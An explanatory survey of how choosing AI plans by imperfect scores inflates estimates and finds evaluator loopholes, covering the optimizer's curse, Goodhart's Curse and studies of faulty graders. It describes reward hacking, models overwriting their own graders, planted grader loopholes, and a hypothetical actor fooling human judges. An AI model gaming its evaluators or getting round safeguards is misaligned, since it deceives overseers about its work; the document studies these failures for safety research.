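# Random estimation noise and systematic evaluation loopholes in selected plans

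## Choosing a plan by an imperfect score

Many AI systems decide what to do by proposing several options, scoring each one and carrying out the one with the highest score. Each option is called a candidate plan. The generator is the model or procedure that proposes the plans, and the evaluator is whatever scores them, which could be a set of software tests, a model trained to predict human ratings, another AI acting as judge, a person or a forecast. Evaluators make mistakes, so a plan may rank first partly because of an error in its score, and it can then turn out worse than expected. Researchers disagree about whether this also explains why AI systems sometimes get past the checks and limits that people put around them.

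*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm that has to do a job, such as putting an apple on a plate, while following rules about how to grip things and keeping clear of obstacles and simulated human hands. The generator is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, and it proposes N short bursts of movement. The evaluator, which the paper calls a verifier, runs each burst through a physics simulator for five control steps and averages two marks to get its score. The safety mark runs from −1 to 0, with 0 for a burst that breaks no rule in the simulation, and the progress mark runs from −1 to 1. The arm carries out the top-scoring burst, then the generator proposes N more, and the cycle repeats for at most 200 control steps.

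Drawing N candidates from a generator and keeping the one with the highest score goes by the name best-of-N. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of training models on human ratings, gives the rule as

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i)$$

where $x$ is the task, $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the candidates and $r$ is the evaluator's score. Nothing here alters the generator. As Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out, every plan that best-of-N returns is one the generator could have produced anyway, so selection only changes how often each plan gets used. Software agents use the same scheme with more stages. A coding agent from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab drafts ten candidate edits for a reported problem, keeps the three that pass the most tests (the model writes the tests too) and leaves the final pick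 to a separate selection step.

The score of the arm's chosen plan can differ from how good the plan really is. Khattar and colleagues deliberately put errors into the verifier's simulator and kept a clean copy, so they could score each chosen burst again without the errors. The second score stands in for the plan's true value, which is how good it is by the standard its designers care about. Outside a laboratory nobody has the clean copy, and designers still have to choose the standard. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, raises the case of a correct answer that a model reached through flawed steps. Giving that answer full marks is right if the designers want correct answers but a mistake if they want valid reasoning.

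### Four parts of a score

Suppose an evaluator scores plan $p$ several times. The score on the $j$-th occasion breaks into four parts:

$$s_j(p) = v(p) + c + e(p) + \varepsilon_j(p)$$

Here $v(p)$ is the true value, and $c is an offset shared by every plan. The term $e(p)$ is an error specific to plan $p$ that stays the same each time the plan is scored, while $\varepsilon_j(p)$ is random noise that takes a new value at each scoring and averages zero. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar equation for AI judges, taken from generalizability theory, a branch of test statistics that traces the variation in scores to its sources. That version combines a judge's random noise and its item-by-item errors into one leftover term. For choosing plans, the two need separate terms because they respond to different remedies.

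The offset covers an evaluator that is lenient or harsh across the board. Zhu and colleagues had five AI models grade answers to the same 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged 9.62 with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and 7.91 with GPT-5.2. That looks alarming, but whatever part of the gap applies to all answers alike makes no difference to who wins. Take two plans, $p$ and $q$, in front of the same evaluator:

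$$s_j(p) - s_j(q) = [v(p) - v(q)] + [e(p) - e(q)] + [\varepsilon_j(p) - \varepsilon_j(q)]$$

A constant offset in the scores cancels when plans are compared. Wahi gives the example of a score equal to the true reward plus a constant, which is wrong about every output but still ranks them all correctly. Something similar holds in training. Gupta and Joshi show that when a training method compares each answer with the average of its group, a constant rate of wrongly accepted answers cancels out. The training signal is weaker but still points in the right direction, as long as the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. This cancellation requires the same evaluator for every plan. If Gemini grades one plan and GPT grades another, the difference in their leniency biases the comparison.

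Fresh noise is the reason the same evaluator can give the same plan two different scores. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to pick the better of two answers, 50 times over for each of 29 questions. On average 13.6% of the verdicts went against that judge's own majority on the question. Averaging deals with this kind of error. The mean of $k$ scorings is

$$\bar{s}_k(p) = v(p) + c + e(p) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \varepsilon_j(p)$$

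and if each $\varepsilon_j$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the draws are unrelated, the last term has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. A hundred scorings shrink it tenfold. They do nothing at all to $e(p)$.

Suppose plan A has a true value of 6 and no persistent error, while plan B has a true value of 5 and the evaluator overrates it by 3 every time. Each scoring also adds fresh noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If each plan is scored once, B comes out 2 points ahead on average, but the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so A still wins roughly 24% of the time. If a hundred scorings of each plan are averaged, that standard deviation falls to about 0.28 and B wins practically always, because averaging removes most of the noise that sometimes let the better plan win.

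Which errors count as fresh depends on what changes between scorings. Some AI judges favour whichever answer comes first, as Yagubyan found with one of the two models. If the order never changes, this bias helps the same answer every time and belongs in $e(p)$, but shuffling the order at each scoring turns it into noise that averages out. Random inputs can also cause a persistent error. One fault that Khattar and colleagues put into their simulator randomly shifts each object's predicted position, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres along each axis. If such shifts hide a collision more often than they produce a false one, the burst's score is too high on average, and that average excess is part of $e(p)$ even though its source is random.

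### Fixed quirks and loopholes

Software tests give a clear example of persistent error. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied short programming exercises that come with about three tests each. A wrong program that passes those tests once will pass them every time. Zhang contrasts this with studies that flip a grader's verdicts at random, with new flips each time. Unlike those flips, a persistent error "does not average out".

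Overrated plans vary in how much they have in common. A fixed quirk is an error particular to one plan, with no describable cause that other plans share. A loophole is an error tied to a describable feature, so the evaluator overrates every plan with that feature. Zhang's wrong programs are close to the quirk end of this range. The 55 in the largest category all differed from one another, and none showed signs of an attempt to game the tests. At the other end, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted loopholes in a grader for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version of the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", right or wrong, and another accepted any answer containing "python".

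Some loopholes are less absurd. In another of the robot arm's faulty simulators, the arm responds more strongly to each command than it does in the clean copy. That simulator gives too high a score to any burst that needs the extra response to reach its target or clear an obstacle.

The distinction between quirks and loopholes matters because a generator can aim at a loophole, even without malice or awareness. Training that reinforces high-scoring answers can make "Certainly" more common because answers with that word keep scoring well, and a model that can read the grader's code might work out the trick directly. A quirk offers no such pattern to learn, since one odd program slipping through gives no hint about which program will slip through next. The generator can still hit a quirk by chance, and it can repeat the same program if the same exercise comes up again, which is why Zhang calls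 an accepted wrong program a "standing reward".

Most of the literature makes only one distinction where two are useful. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if it doesn't depend on the question or the answer once you know whether the answer is right, and systematic otherwise. Gupta and Joshi adopt this distinction and add that a model in training can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. Fixed quirks don't fit this well, because they depend on the answer and so are systematic by definition, but there is no general way to learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi partly address this by calling a wrong acceptance "exploitable" if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. How an error is classified can also change as we learn more about it. Fifty-five programs that look unrelated may turn out to share a cause, such as a type of input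 that the three tests never try, and they would then count as 55 instances of a loophole.

An audit can tell these errors apart up to a point. *MAWILE* (2026) describes a workbench for inspecting AI judges. The judge first scores each item repeatedly, which establishes a baseline verdict and measures the fresh noise, or how often the judge disagrees with itself. The auditor then alters the judge's prompt, the rubric, the question or the answer, and looks for shifts larger than that noise. If a change to the answer moves the score without affecting the answer's quality, it has probably exposed a loophole. This procedure does not detect fixed quirks or loopholes that no auditor thought to test. Finding those requires a separate measure of the plan's true value.

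### Two meanings of "independent"

People who write about selection often assume that an evaluator's errors are independent, which can mean two things. Errors can be independent across plans, so that the error on one plan gives no information about the error on another, or across scorings, so that the error in one scoring of a plan gives no information about the error in the next. Averaging repeated scores works only when errors are independent across scorings.

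Imagine an evaluator that computes a random-looking number from the exact text of each plan and adds it to the true value. Change one comma and the number changes completely, so the errors are as independent across plans as any statistician could wish. Score the same text a thousand times and the same number comes back a thousand times. The opposite arrangement is possible too. Picture an AI judge that is more generous in some sessions than in others, equally so to every plan it sees in that session. Its errors are perfectly correlated across plans, but each session brings a new one, so averaging over sessions removes them. (Within a single session they act as an offset and can't affect the ranking anyway.)

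In symbols, let persistent errors vary from plan to plan with standard deviation $\tau$. Leaving the offset aside, the error in an average of $k$ scorings then has variance

$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

and no value of $k$ brings that below $\tau^2$. The correlation between the errors in two scorings of the same plan is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. Independence across scorings makes this zero, which forces $\tau$ to be zero. Independence across plans puts no limit on $\tau$ whatever.

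The word "correlated" causes the same confusion. *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay on a term that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined, lists "mostly correlated and little uncorrelated noise" among the conditions that would let an agent reason well about a very large set of options. This holds if the noise is correlated across all the options, because an error that is the same for every option doesn't change their ranking. Correlation across judges is a problem, because a second judge that errs on the same plans as the first adds little. Gupta and Joshi count it among the faults of AI judges. If the correlation covers only the plans with a particular feature, the correlated error is a loophole.

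### Disappointment and circumvention

The overestimate of a chosen plan is its score minus its true value, or $c + e(p) + \varepsilon_j(p)$ in the notation above. When it is large, the plan will disappoint whoever relied on the score. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, gives an everyday example in its *Research Update* (2025). On 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Automatic tests overstate the value of such code. No defence failed, though, because the tests were there to measure whether the code worked, and it did.

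Safeguard circumvention means carrying out a plan that defeats or avoids a check, limit or monitor meant to constrain the system. It does not require intent. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes training set-ups in which the model can overwrite its own evaluator, so that a submitted program may replace the code that is supposed to grade it. This is also reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The two often coincide, but an agent that does its intended task and switches off a monitor along the way has circumvented a safeguard without hacking any reward.

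The robot arm is a harder case. Khattar and colleagues distinguish two ways an unsafe movement can be selected. In an accepted unsafe choice, the simulator predicts the violation, but the progress mark outweighs it. For example, a burst with marks of −0.2 for safety and 0.6 for progress averages 0.2, which beats a harmless burst with marks of 0 and 0.3. In a missed unsafe choice, the simulator predicts no violation, but one occurs. A missed unsafe choice meets the definition of circumvention because it gets past a check meant to stop it, though it is far from an agent disabling its monitor. In an accepted unsafe choice, the check worked, so any fault lies in the weight someone gave safety in the scoring rule.

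Views differ on whether the statistics of extreme scores explain why AI systems get round safeguards, or only why chosen plans disappoint. One view is that selection mainly makes the winner look better than it is, since the highest of many uncertain scores tends to be a lucky one (the optimizer's curse). A second is that hard selection finds loopholes without any intent, because a search for very high scores also finds plans that are scored too high. A third is that systems get round safeguards because of what the evaluator leaves unchecked, such as an unmonitored channel or a side effect left out of the score, and that how hard the system selects is secondary.

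## The view that selection mainly makes the winner look better than it is

The term "optimizer's curse" comes from Smith and Winkler's (2006) *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about business decisions. They imagine an executive whose analysts have estimated the value of several investments and recommend the one with the highest estimate. She finds nothing wrong with the analysis but rightly doubts that estimate.

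Suppose every estimate is unbiased, so that if the analysts repeated their work on one investment many times, the results would average out to its true value. The estimate for the recommended investment will still tend to be too high. The analysts recommended it because its estimate was high, and a high estimate is usually due partly to the investment being good and partly to errors that happened to raise it.

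In the simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The chosen option is worth zero, so the decision-maker should expect a disappointment of 0.85, even though no single estimate is biased. The expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

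Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that doesn't depend on bell curves. Let $w$ be the plan with the top score and $b$ the plan that is truly best. Then

$$s(w) - v(w) \;\ge\; s(b) - v(w) \;\ge\; s(b) - v(b)$$

because $w$ scores at least as high as $b$, and $b$ is worth at least as much as $w$. If scores are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the overestimate on the left averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if the best plan always wins.

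Three equally good options are the worst case, since the choice between them depends only on noise. Smith and Winkler also tried options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. Their original figures for this case were too low because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. At Δ = 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (originally reported as 0.22) and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At Δ = 3, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

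### A hundred plans

Real candidates differ in quality, so a more useful example varies both the true values and the noise. Suppose a generator proposes 100 plans whose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator adds independent noise with the same mean and standard deviation, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51, so the winning score averages $2.51 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 3.55.

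How much of that is real? Quality and noise contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any plan's score is true value and half is luck. The winner is worth about 1.77 and its score is about 1.77 too high. *Learn from What We HAVE* gives a general version of this calculation. In that 2025 paper, the expected advantage of the top scorer over an average candidate is approximately

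$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}} \; m_N$$

where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the true values, $\sigma_\varepsilon$ that of the noise, and $m_N$ the expected maximum of $N$ standard bell-curve draws.

A winning plan that scores 3.55 but is worth 1.77 would badly disappoint anyone who took the score at face value, but it is still better than about 96% of the candidates, and a plan picked at random would be worth 0 on average. Selection also almost never picks a very bad plan. About 2.3% of the candidates have a true value below −2, yet the chance that one of them wins is less than one in a million, because it would need enormous luck to outscore 99 others. These results are the main support for the view that selection under noise produces overestimates and little else.

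Noise does have one other cost, which is that the winner is often not the best plan available. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study randomized experiments in which a company tests several treatments and adopts the one with the best result. They split the overestimate into two parts:

$$s(w) - v(w) = [s(w) - v(b)] + [v(b) - v(w)]$$

The regret, $v(b) - v(w)$, is the value lost by not choosing the best plan. In the example, the best of the 100 plans is worth 2.51 on average, so the regret is about 0.73. The remaining 1.04 of the overestimate is the amount by which the winner's score exceeds the best plan's true value.

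If the evaluator instead scores each plan 16 times and averages the results, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to 0.25. The winner then has an average score of 2.58 and an average true value of 2.43, so the overestimate drops from about 1.77 to about 0.15. Regret also drops, to about 0.07.

The same calculation for other numbers of plans gives:

| Plans | Expected maximum of standard draws | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overestimate | Overestimate with 16 scorings each |
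|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.20 |

Going from 10 plans to 1,000 takes a hundred times as many candidates and only about doubles the overestimate. The expected maximum never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its own analysis of best-of-N, and this is a very slow-growing function. The winner's true value grows at the same pace as its overestimate, so a wider search in this setting brings more disappointment and a better plan. *Whether or Where?* (2026) has a related result for true values that have an upper limit. With bell-curve noise, the average true value of the best-of-N choice climbs towards that limit as N grows. (Heavy-tailed noise can break this pattern.)

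### Correcting the score without changing the choice

Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as evidence about a plan's value. Before looking at the scores, the decision-maker writes down a prior, a probability distribution for how good the options are likely to be. She also needs an estimate of how noisy the scores are. She then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the scores, which gives each plan a posterior mean (its average true value given everything she has seen), and chooses the plan with the highest one. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay explaining the method, emphasises that the adjustment has to happen before the choice.

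If true values and noise both follow bell curves, and every score is equally noisy, the posterior mean is

$$\hat{v}(p) = m + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,\bigl(s(p) - m\bigr)$$

where $m$ is the average true value. The formula pulls each score towards the average, and pulls harder when the noise is large. With 100 plans scored once each, $m$ is 0 and the fraction is one half, so the winning score of 3.55 becomes 1.77, which is what the plan is worth on average.

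The expected disappointment is then zero, because the scores determine which plan is chosen, and that plan's corrected score, its posterior mean, is by definition its average true value given those scores. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets out this argument and adds that always picking the plan with the highest posterior mean does at least as well on average as any other rule that uses the same scores.

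Choosing the top scorer remains the best policy in the example because the correction halves every score, which keeps the plans in the same order. The plan with the highest raw score therefore also has the highest posterior mean, and no other use of the same scores would find a better plan on average. If some scores are noisier than others, the correction can change the order.

Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on his statistics blog. He says the optimizer isn't making bad decisions, but the estimate of what those decisions are worth is too optimistic. The simulations by Berman and colleagues also fit this view. The best method for estimating the winner's value depended on how much the treatments differed. But to keep regret low, Berman and colleagues recommend simply picking the treatment with the highest observed average.

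The weak point of the Bayesian correction is the prior. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions would come from, and the correction guarantees zero disappointment only if they are right. Suppose the decision-maker with 100 plans believes the true values have a standard deviation of 2 when it is actually 1. She multiplies scores by 0.8 instead of 0.5, expects the winner to be worth about 2.84, and is still too optimistic by about 1.06. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, errors usually go in this direction because people who know little about their options tend to choose a prior that is too wide. She still chooses the same plan as she would with the correct prior.

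### Systems that rewrite their own instructions

Some AI systems try to improve by editing their own instructions and keeping the edits that score well. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (October 2026), Hu and Tang measured how much these systems' scores overstate their progress. Qwen language models began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The system scored them on a fixed set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction, a rule known as greedy acceptance.

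There were three tasks. TREC asks the model to sort questions into 50 types, Banking77 to sort bank customers' messages into 77 types, and GSM8K to solve grade-school mathematics problems. The set used for selection had 16, 64 or 256 questions. Hu and Tang also scored the resulting instructions on 600 held-out questions, which played no part in selection and so give a fair estimate of true accuracy. They preregistered the main study, meaning that they fixed its design and five hypotheses in writing before the first of its 336 runs. (They finished the analysis script ten minutes after launch, when 16 runs were complete.)

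With 16 selection questions, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model and task. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the systems' own scores rose by 12.5 points, but none of this apparent progress was real, since held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it had started, a change too small to distinguish from zero. On TREC, much of the apparent progress was real. The smaller of the two models tested gained 13.7 held-out points with 16 selection questions and 24.2 with 256, so better measurement also led to better choices. On GSM8K, no setting improved held-out accuracy much.

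GEPA, a prompt optimizer that evolves instructions in a similar way, had the same problem. With 16 validation questions, the improvement on TREC estimated from its scores was 38.8 points, but the real improvement was 19.2.

The size of these overestimates roughly matches the theory. In an analysis added afterwards, Hu and Tang examined 72 rewrites that systems had accepted in the first round, when no earlier choice had used the same questions. The noise model implied average overstatements of 9.0 points with 16 questions, 3.8 with 64 and 1.3 with 256. The observed averages were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. The model was off by several points on individual tasks, so the match is looser than the 16-question averages suggest.

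The error in this study is closer to a fixed quirk than to fresh noise, because an instruction that happens to suit the 16 selection questions will suit them every time. The optimizer's curse still applies, since it only requires luck to differ between plans, whether or not that luck would recur. The remedy is different, though, and here it is to use more questions or different ones. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions never used for selection, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, although a typical estimate was still off by about 6 points.

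Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules for accepting edits in a system that overrates them, and none beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. One rule required a statistically significant improvement, one chose a rewrite on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half, and one applied a Bayesian correction with a prior taken from pilot runs. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead, and the confirmation rule finished 1.6 points behind. The significance test did worst on TREC, where it lost 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

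Part of the reason may be that greedy acceptance is stricter than it looks. Luck has usually inflated the current instruction's score, which makes it harder for a new version to beat. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, though they did not isolate its effect. They also show that a system can get worse while reporting gains if its rewrites are mostly harmful and too similar to distinguish with the test.

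This is good evidence that selection can produce large overestimates without any special tendency to cheat. It is much weaker evidence about safeguards, because none of the three tasks had any safeguards for a rewrite to bypass.

### When plans share the same luck

In most of the examples so far, each plan's estimate has its own independent noise. In practice, estimates often share errors. For example, when analysts compare several ways to develop an oil field, every estimate may depend on the same guess about how much oil is there.

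Positive correlation between plans' estimation errors reduces the upward bias in the winner's estimate. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate is too high on average. If the errors always match, the winner's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so it is right on average.

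Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, work out how large the bias can get for any shape of noise, with computer-checked proofs. Let $Z_i$ be the noise in the score of candidate $i$, $M$ the number of candidates, $V$ the sum of their noise variances and $\bar{Z}$ the average of their errors. The bias can't exceed the expected value of the largest error, and

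$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i Z_i\right] \le \sqrt{\frac{M-1}{M}}\;\sqrt{V - M\,\mathbb{E}[\bar{Z}^2]}$$

Errors that the candidates share show up in $\bar{Z}$, and the formula subtracts them. Suppose each candidate's noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The bound then simplifies to

$$\sigma\,\frac{M-1}{\sqrt{M}}\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

For eight candidates, this is about 2.47σ when the errors are uncorrelated, half that when their correlation is 0.75, and zero when the errors are identical.

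In their headline results, the bias is at most $\sqrt{(M-1)/(2M)}\,\sqrt{V}$ for independent noise and at most $\frac{M-1}{M}\sqrt{V}$ for noise with no negative correlations. For eight candidates, the multipliers of $\sqrt{V}$ are 0.66 and 0.875. The larger limit comes from noise that has zero correlation but is not independent, so the difference between the limits does not show that correlation increases the bias. When every correlation is positive, the bias is always below the larger limit.

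Viakhirev and colleagues also tested eight configurations of one Qwen model, which differed in how randomly it chose its words, whether it was given worked examples and whether it reasoned step by step. They used 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to pick the most accurate configuration. The winning score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by an average of 3.09 points when all eight answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.87 points when each answered a separate set of eight.

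Correlation explains only some of that difference. The standard deviation of a score based on eight questions is about 2.8 times that of a score based on 64, and the shared test also required 512 answers from the model instead of 64. Still, because all eight configurations shared the same questions, an unusually easy or hard set affected them alike.

The experiment also compared the winner's score with its actual accuracy. With shared questions, the chosen configuration was only 0.44 points less accurate than the best one. With separate questions, it was still only 2.54 points less accurate, even though the winning score overstated its accuracy by almost 19 points.

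### Errors unrelated to what the plan does

The optimizer's curse fully explains what goes wrong in selection only if the errors are unrelated to what the plans do. Smith and Winkler's theorem requires only that errors average zero for given true values, and an evaluator can meet that condition while still favouring a particular kind of plan.

Suppose that, at every level of true value, one plan in ten has a drawback that the evaluator misses. The evaluator scores those plans 0.9 too high and all the others 0.1 too low. The errors average out to zero, so the theorem applies and the winner's true value will tend to fall below its score. But plans with a missed drawback will now win more than a tenth of the time. The theorem does not cover this effect, because it concerns only the size of the winner's overestimate. The conclusion that selection does little besides inflate the winner's score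 depends on a further assumption, that two equally good plans have the same chances of an error in their favor, whatever each of them does.

Hu and Tang came close to meeting this condition by drawing their selection questions and held-out questions at random from the same pool, so an instruction could do unusually well on the selection questions by chance, but no type of instruction had a built-in advantage on them. Most evaluators, like the robot arm's faulty simulators, don't randomly sample what their designers care about.

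*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the overestimate can be made as large as one likes. A model predicts the outcome of a treatment that can take any value from 0 to 1. The model is accurate and well calibrated overall, it learned from data in which treatments were assigned at random, and the analyst uses separate data to choose and to evaluate. Yet the model recommends a treatment of exactly 1, where it predicts a high outcome and the true outcome is zero. Its overall accuracy does not reveal this error, because the treatment with the best forecast lies in a part of the range where the model performs much worse.

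## The view that hard selection finds loopholes without any intent

The treatment model recommends the treatment it gets wrong, though nothing in the procedure is designed to find the mistake. People who hold the second view of selection think the same will happen with safeguards. They expect that a system that searches hard enough for high scores will find the plans whose scores are wrong, and that some of those plans will get round the checks people set up.

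The best-known version of this argument is Yudkowsky's "Goodhart's Curse". It combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, which people usually state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

### Goodhart's Curse step by step

Let $V$ be what people truly value and $U$ the measure that an AI maximizes. Suppose $U$ is a noisy but unbiased estimate of $V$ for each option. By the optimizer's curse, the option with the highest $U$ will still tend to be one where $U$ is above $V$. (Options with noisier estimates have an extra advantage, which *Goodhart's Curse* illustrates with ten actions, five of them bad.)

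The more options a system considers, the larger the error in the winner's score tends to be. Yudkowsky applies this to searches that never list their options, such as gradient ascent, which changes a plan in small steps that raise its score. Gradient ascent still selects one plan from an enormous space, and if the scoring is flawed, the steps also lead toward plans whose scores are too high. He expects the problem to get worse as AI becomes more powerful, because a wider search can find smaller flaws.

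Smith and Winkler's analysts misjudge what an investment is worth, but a measure can also be accurate and still be the wrong one. The essay's example is IBM, which once paid programmers for each line of code they wrote. The line counts were accurate, but they didn't measure how useful the code was. In both situations $U$ ends up above $V$, so Yudkowsky expects a hard search to find errors of both kinds.

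Yudkowsky expects the same of the Bayesian correction. With the hundred plans, a wrong prior didn't affect which plan was chosen, but he worries about a prior that is wrong for some plans and right for others. That kind of mistake changes which plan is chosen, and a wide search favours the plans that benefit from it.

From the outside, such a system would seem to be hunting for loopholes. Yudkowsky compares it to a genie that grants wishes in ways the wisher hates. The genie has no malice and doesn't need to know what the wisher meant. It looks for plans with very large values of $U$, and for those plans $U$ is unusually likely to exceed $V$.

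### The estimate, the target and the values

An obvious remedy is to have the AI treat $U$ as a guess about human values and improve the guess as it learns. Yudkowsky's answer is to separate three things. $V$ is still what people truly value. $T$ is the formal target, meaning whatever the designers actually told the AI to learn about, in the hope that it amounts to $V$. $U$ is the AI's current estimate of $T$. For any plan $p$,

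$$U(p) - V(p) = [U(p) - T(p)] + [T(p) - V(p)]$$

Learning shrinks the first bracket. It does nothing to the second, because all the evidence the AI gathers is evidence about $T$.

In Yudkowsky's example, the designers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats what people do and say as evidence, and it listens when someone tells it that killing the housecat is bad. Later it scans a brain in full detail and learns exactly what $T$ is. Giving everyone heroin turns out to satisfy the designers' definition best. People shout at the AI to stop, but it already knows $T$, so it learns nothing more about it from the shouting.

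Learning more about the formal target can make an AI's choice worse. Suppose plan A has a true value of 6 and scores 6 on the target, while plan B has a true value of 1 but scores 8. At first, the AI's estimates of these scores happen to be right on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for A and 4 for B. As a precaution, the AI subtracts one standard deviation from each estimate, which leaves 5 for A and 4 for B, so it picks A. Once it has learned the target exactly, it has no uncertainty to subtract, and it picks B by 8 to 6.

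Yudkowsky thinks that keeping the AI permanently uncertain would fail too. If no evidence can settle what $T$ is, then people's protests aren't evidence about it either, and the AI has no reason to heed them. If the AI is instead so cautious that it never underestimates the gap between $U$ and $V$, it may never act, and its programmers will be tempted to switch the caution off in cases that look safe.

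Yudkowsky's own argument therefore involves both errors in this debate. The gap between $U$ and $T$ is an estimation error, the kind the optimizer's curse describes. It need not be fresh noise, since an AI that rescores a plan with the same knowledge may repeat the mistake. The gap between $T$ and $V$ is an error in what the designers wrote down, and it is a loophole when it belongs to a describable type of plan, such as drugging people. Selection favours plans with either error. But the premise that $T$ exceeds $V$ for some plans comes from Goodhart's law and the difficulty of writing down what people want, not from the optimizer's curse.

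### Why a search needs no adversary

Yudkowsky makes the case about intent most clearly in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue on computer security from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. A program takes in one kilobyte at a time, which allows about $10^{2400}$ different inputs. Suppose $10^{100}$ of them, or one in $10^{2300}$, make it misbehave. If a billion inputs arrive every second and have no connection with the faults, the program will run correctly until the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program and wants to break it might still find a bad input.

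The security expert in the dialogue then replies that "the optimization part" is what matters, correcting her listener, who has taken this to be a story about clever enemies. She says any process that favours the inputs that cause trouble is enough, whether or not a person is behind it.

This is a good argument that loopholes can be found without intent, but it doesn't show that a large number of tries is enough, since a billion random inputs a second achieve nothing. "Hard selection" can mean keeping the best of many draws or steering the proposals towards higher scores, and the dialogue only supports worrying about the steering. Best-of-N alone doesn't steer, so if the generator proposes a certain trick once in a trillion times, the trick will in practice never be among the N bursts of movement a robot arm chooses from. Training does steer the proposals, which is how Egashira and colleagues'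 word "Certainly" can spread.

Steering also requires a series of small changes that each raise the score, so it won't reach a trick that scores well only once it is complete. A reader's comment on *Goodhart's Curse* suggests that such series are common when the input has a great many dimensions to adjust, as an image does. Researchers can often make an image classifier give a wrong answer by adjusting many pixels slightly, choosing each adjustment to push the classifier's output in the desired direction. The commenter thinks the curse is mostly this problem in another form, and that it depends on inputs having that many dimensions, which a detailed plan of action has.

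### Taking the maximum over every plan

The AI researcher Alex Turner considers an extreme case of the argument, in which an actor proposes plans, a grader rates them, and the actor's only aim is a high rating. Say the job is to make diamonds and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the actor can consider every possible sequence of actions, it will also consider the sequences that fool the grader. With ten possible actions at each of a hundred steps, there are $10^{100}$ sequences.

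Even a very careful grader is vulnerable to this. Turner imagines one made up of enhanced humans who think about each plan for 5,000 years before scoring it. He argues that human minds are not secure systems, so some plan would impair the judges who studied it and lead them to give it an enormous score. No honest plan for making diamonds could score as high. The actor doesn't have to tamper with any equipment, since the grader may be just a function that the actor uses while planning. Turner expects the same failure with an easier goal, such as planting flowers.

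He concludes that nobody should build such a system, and that capable AI doesn't have to work this way. When people plan a trip to the shops, they consider two or three options, and most of the work goes into deciding what to think about. An agent that wants diamonds could reflect on its own planning in the same way. It could predict that a search through every conceivable plan would turn up one that looks wonderful but would produce few diamonds. Because it wants diamonds, it has a reason not to search like that.

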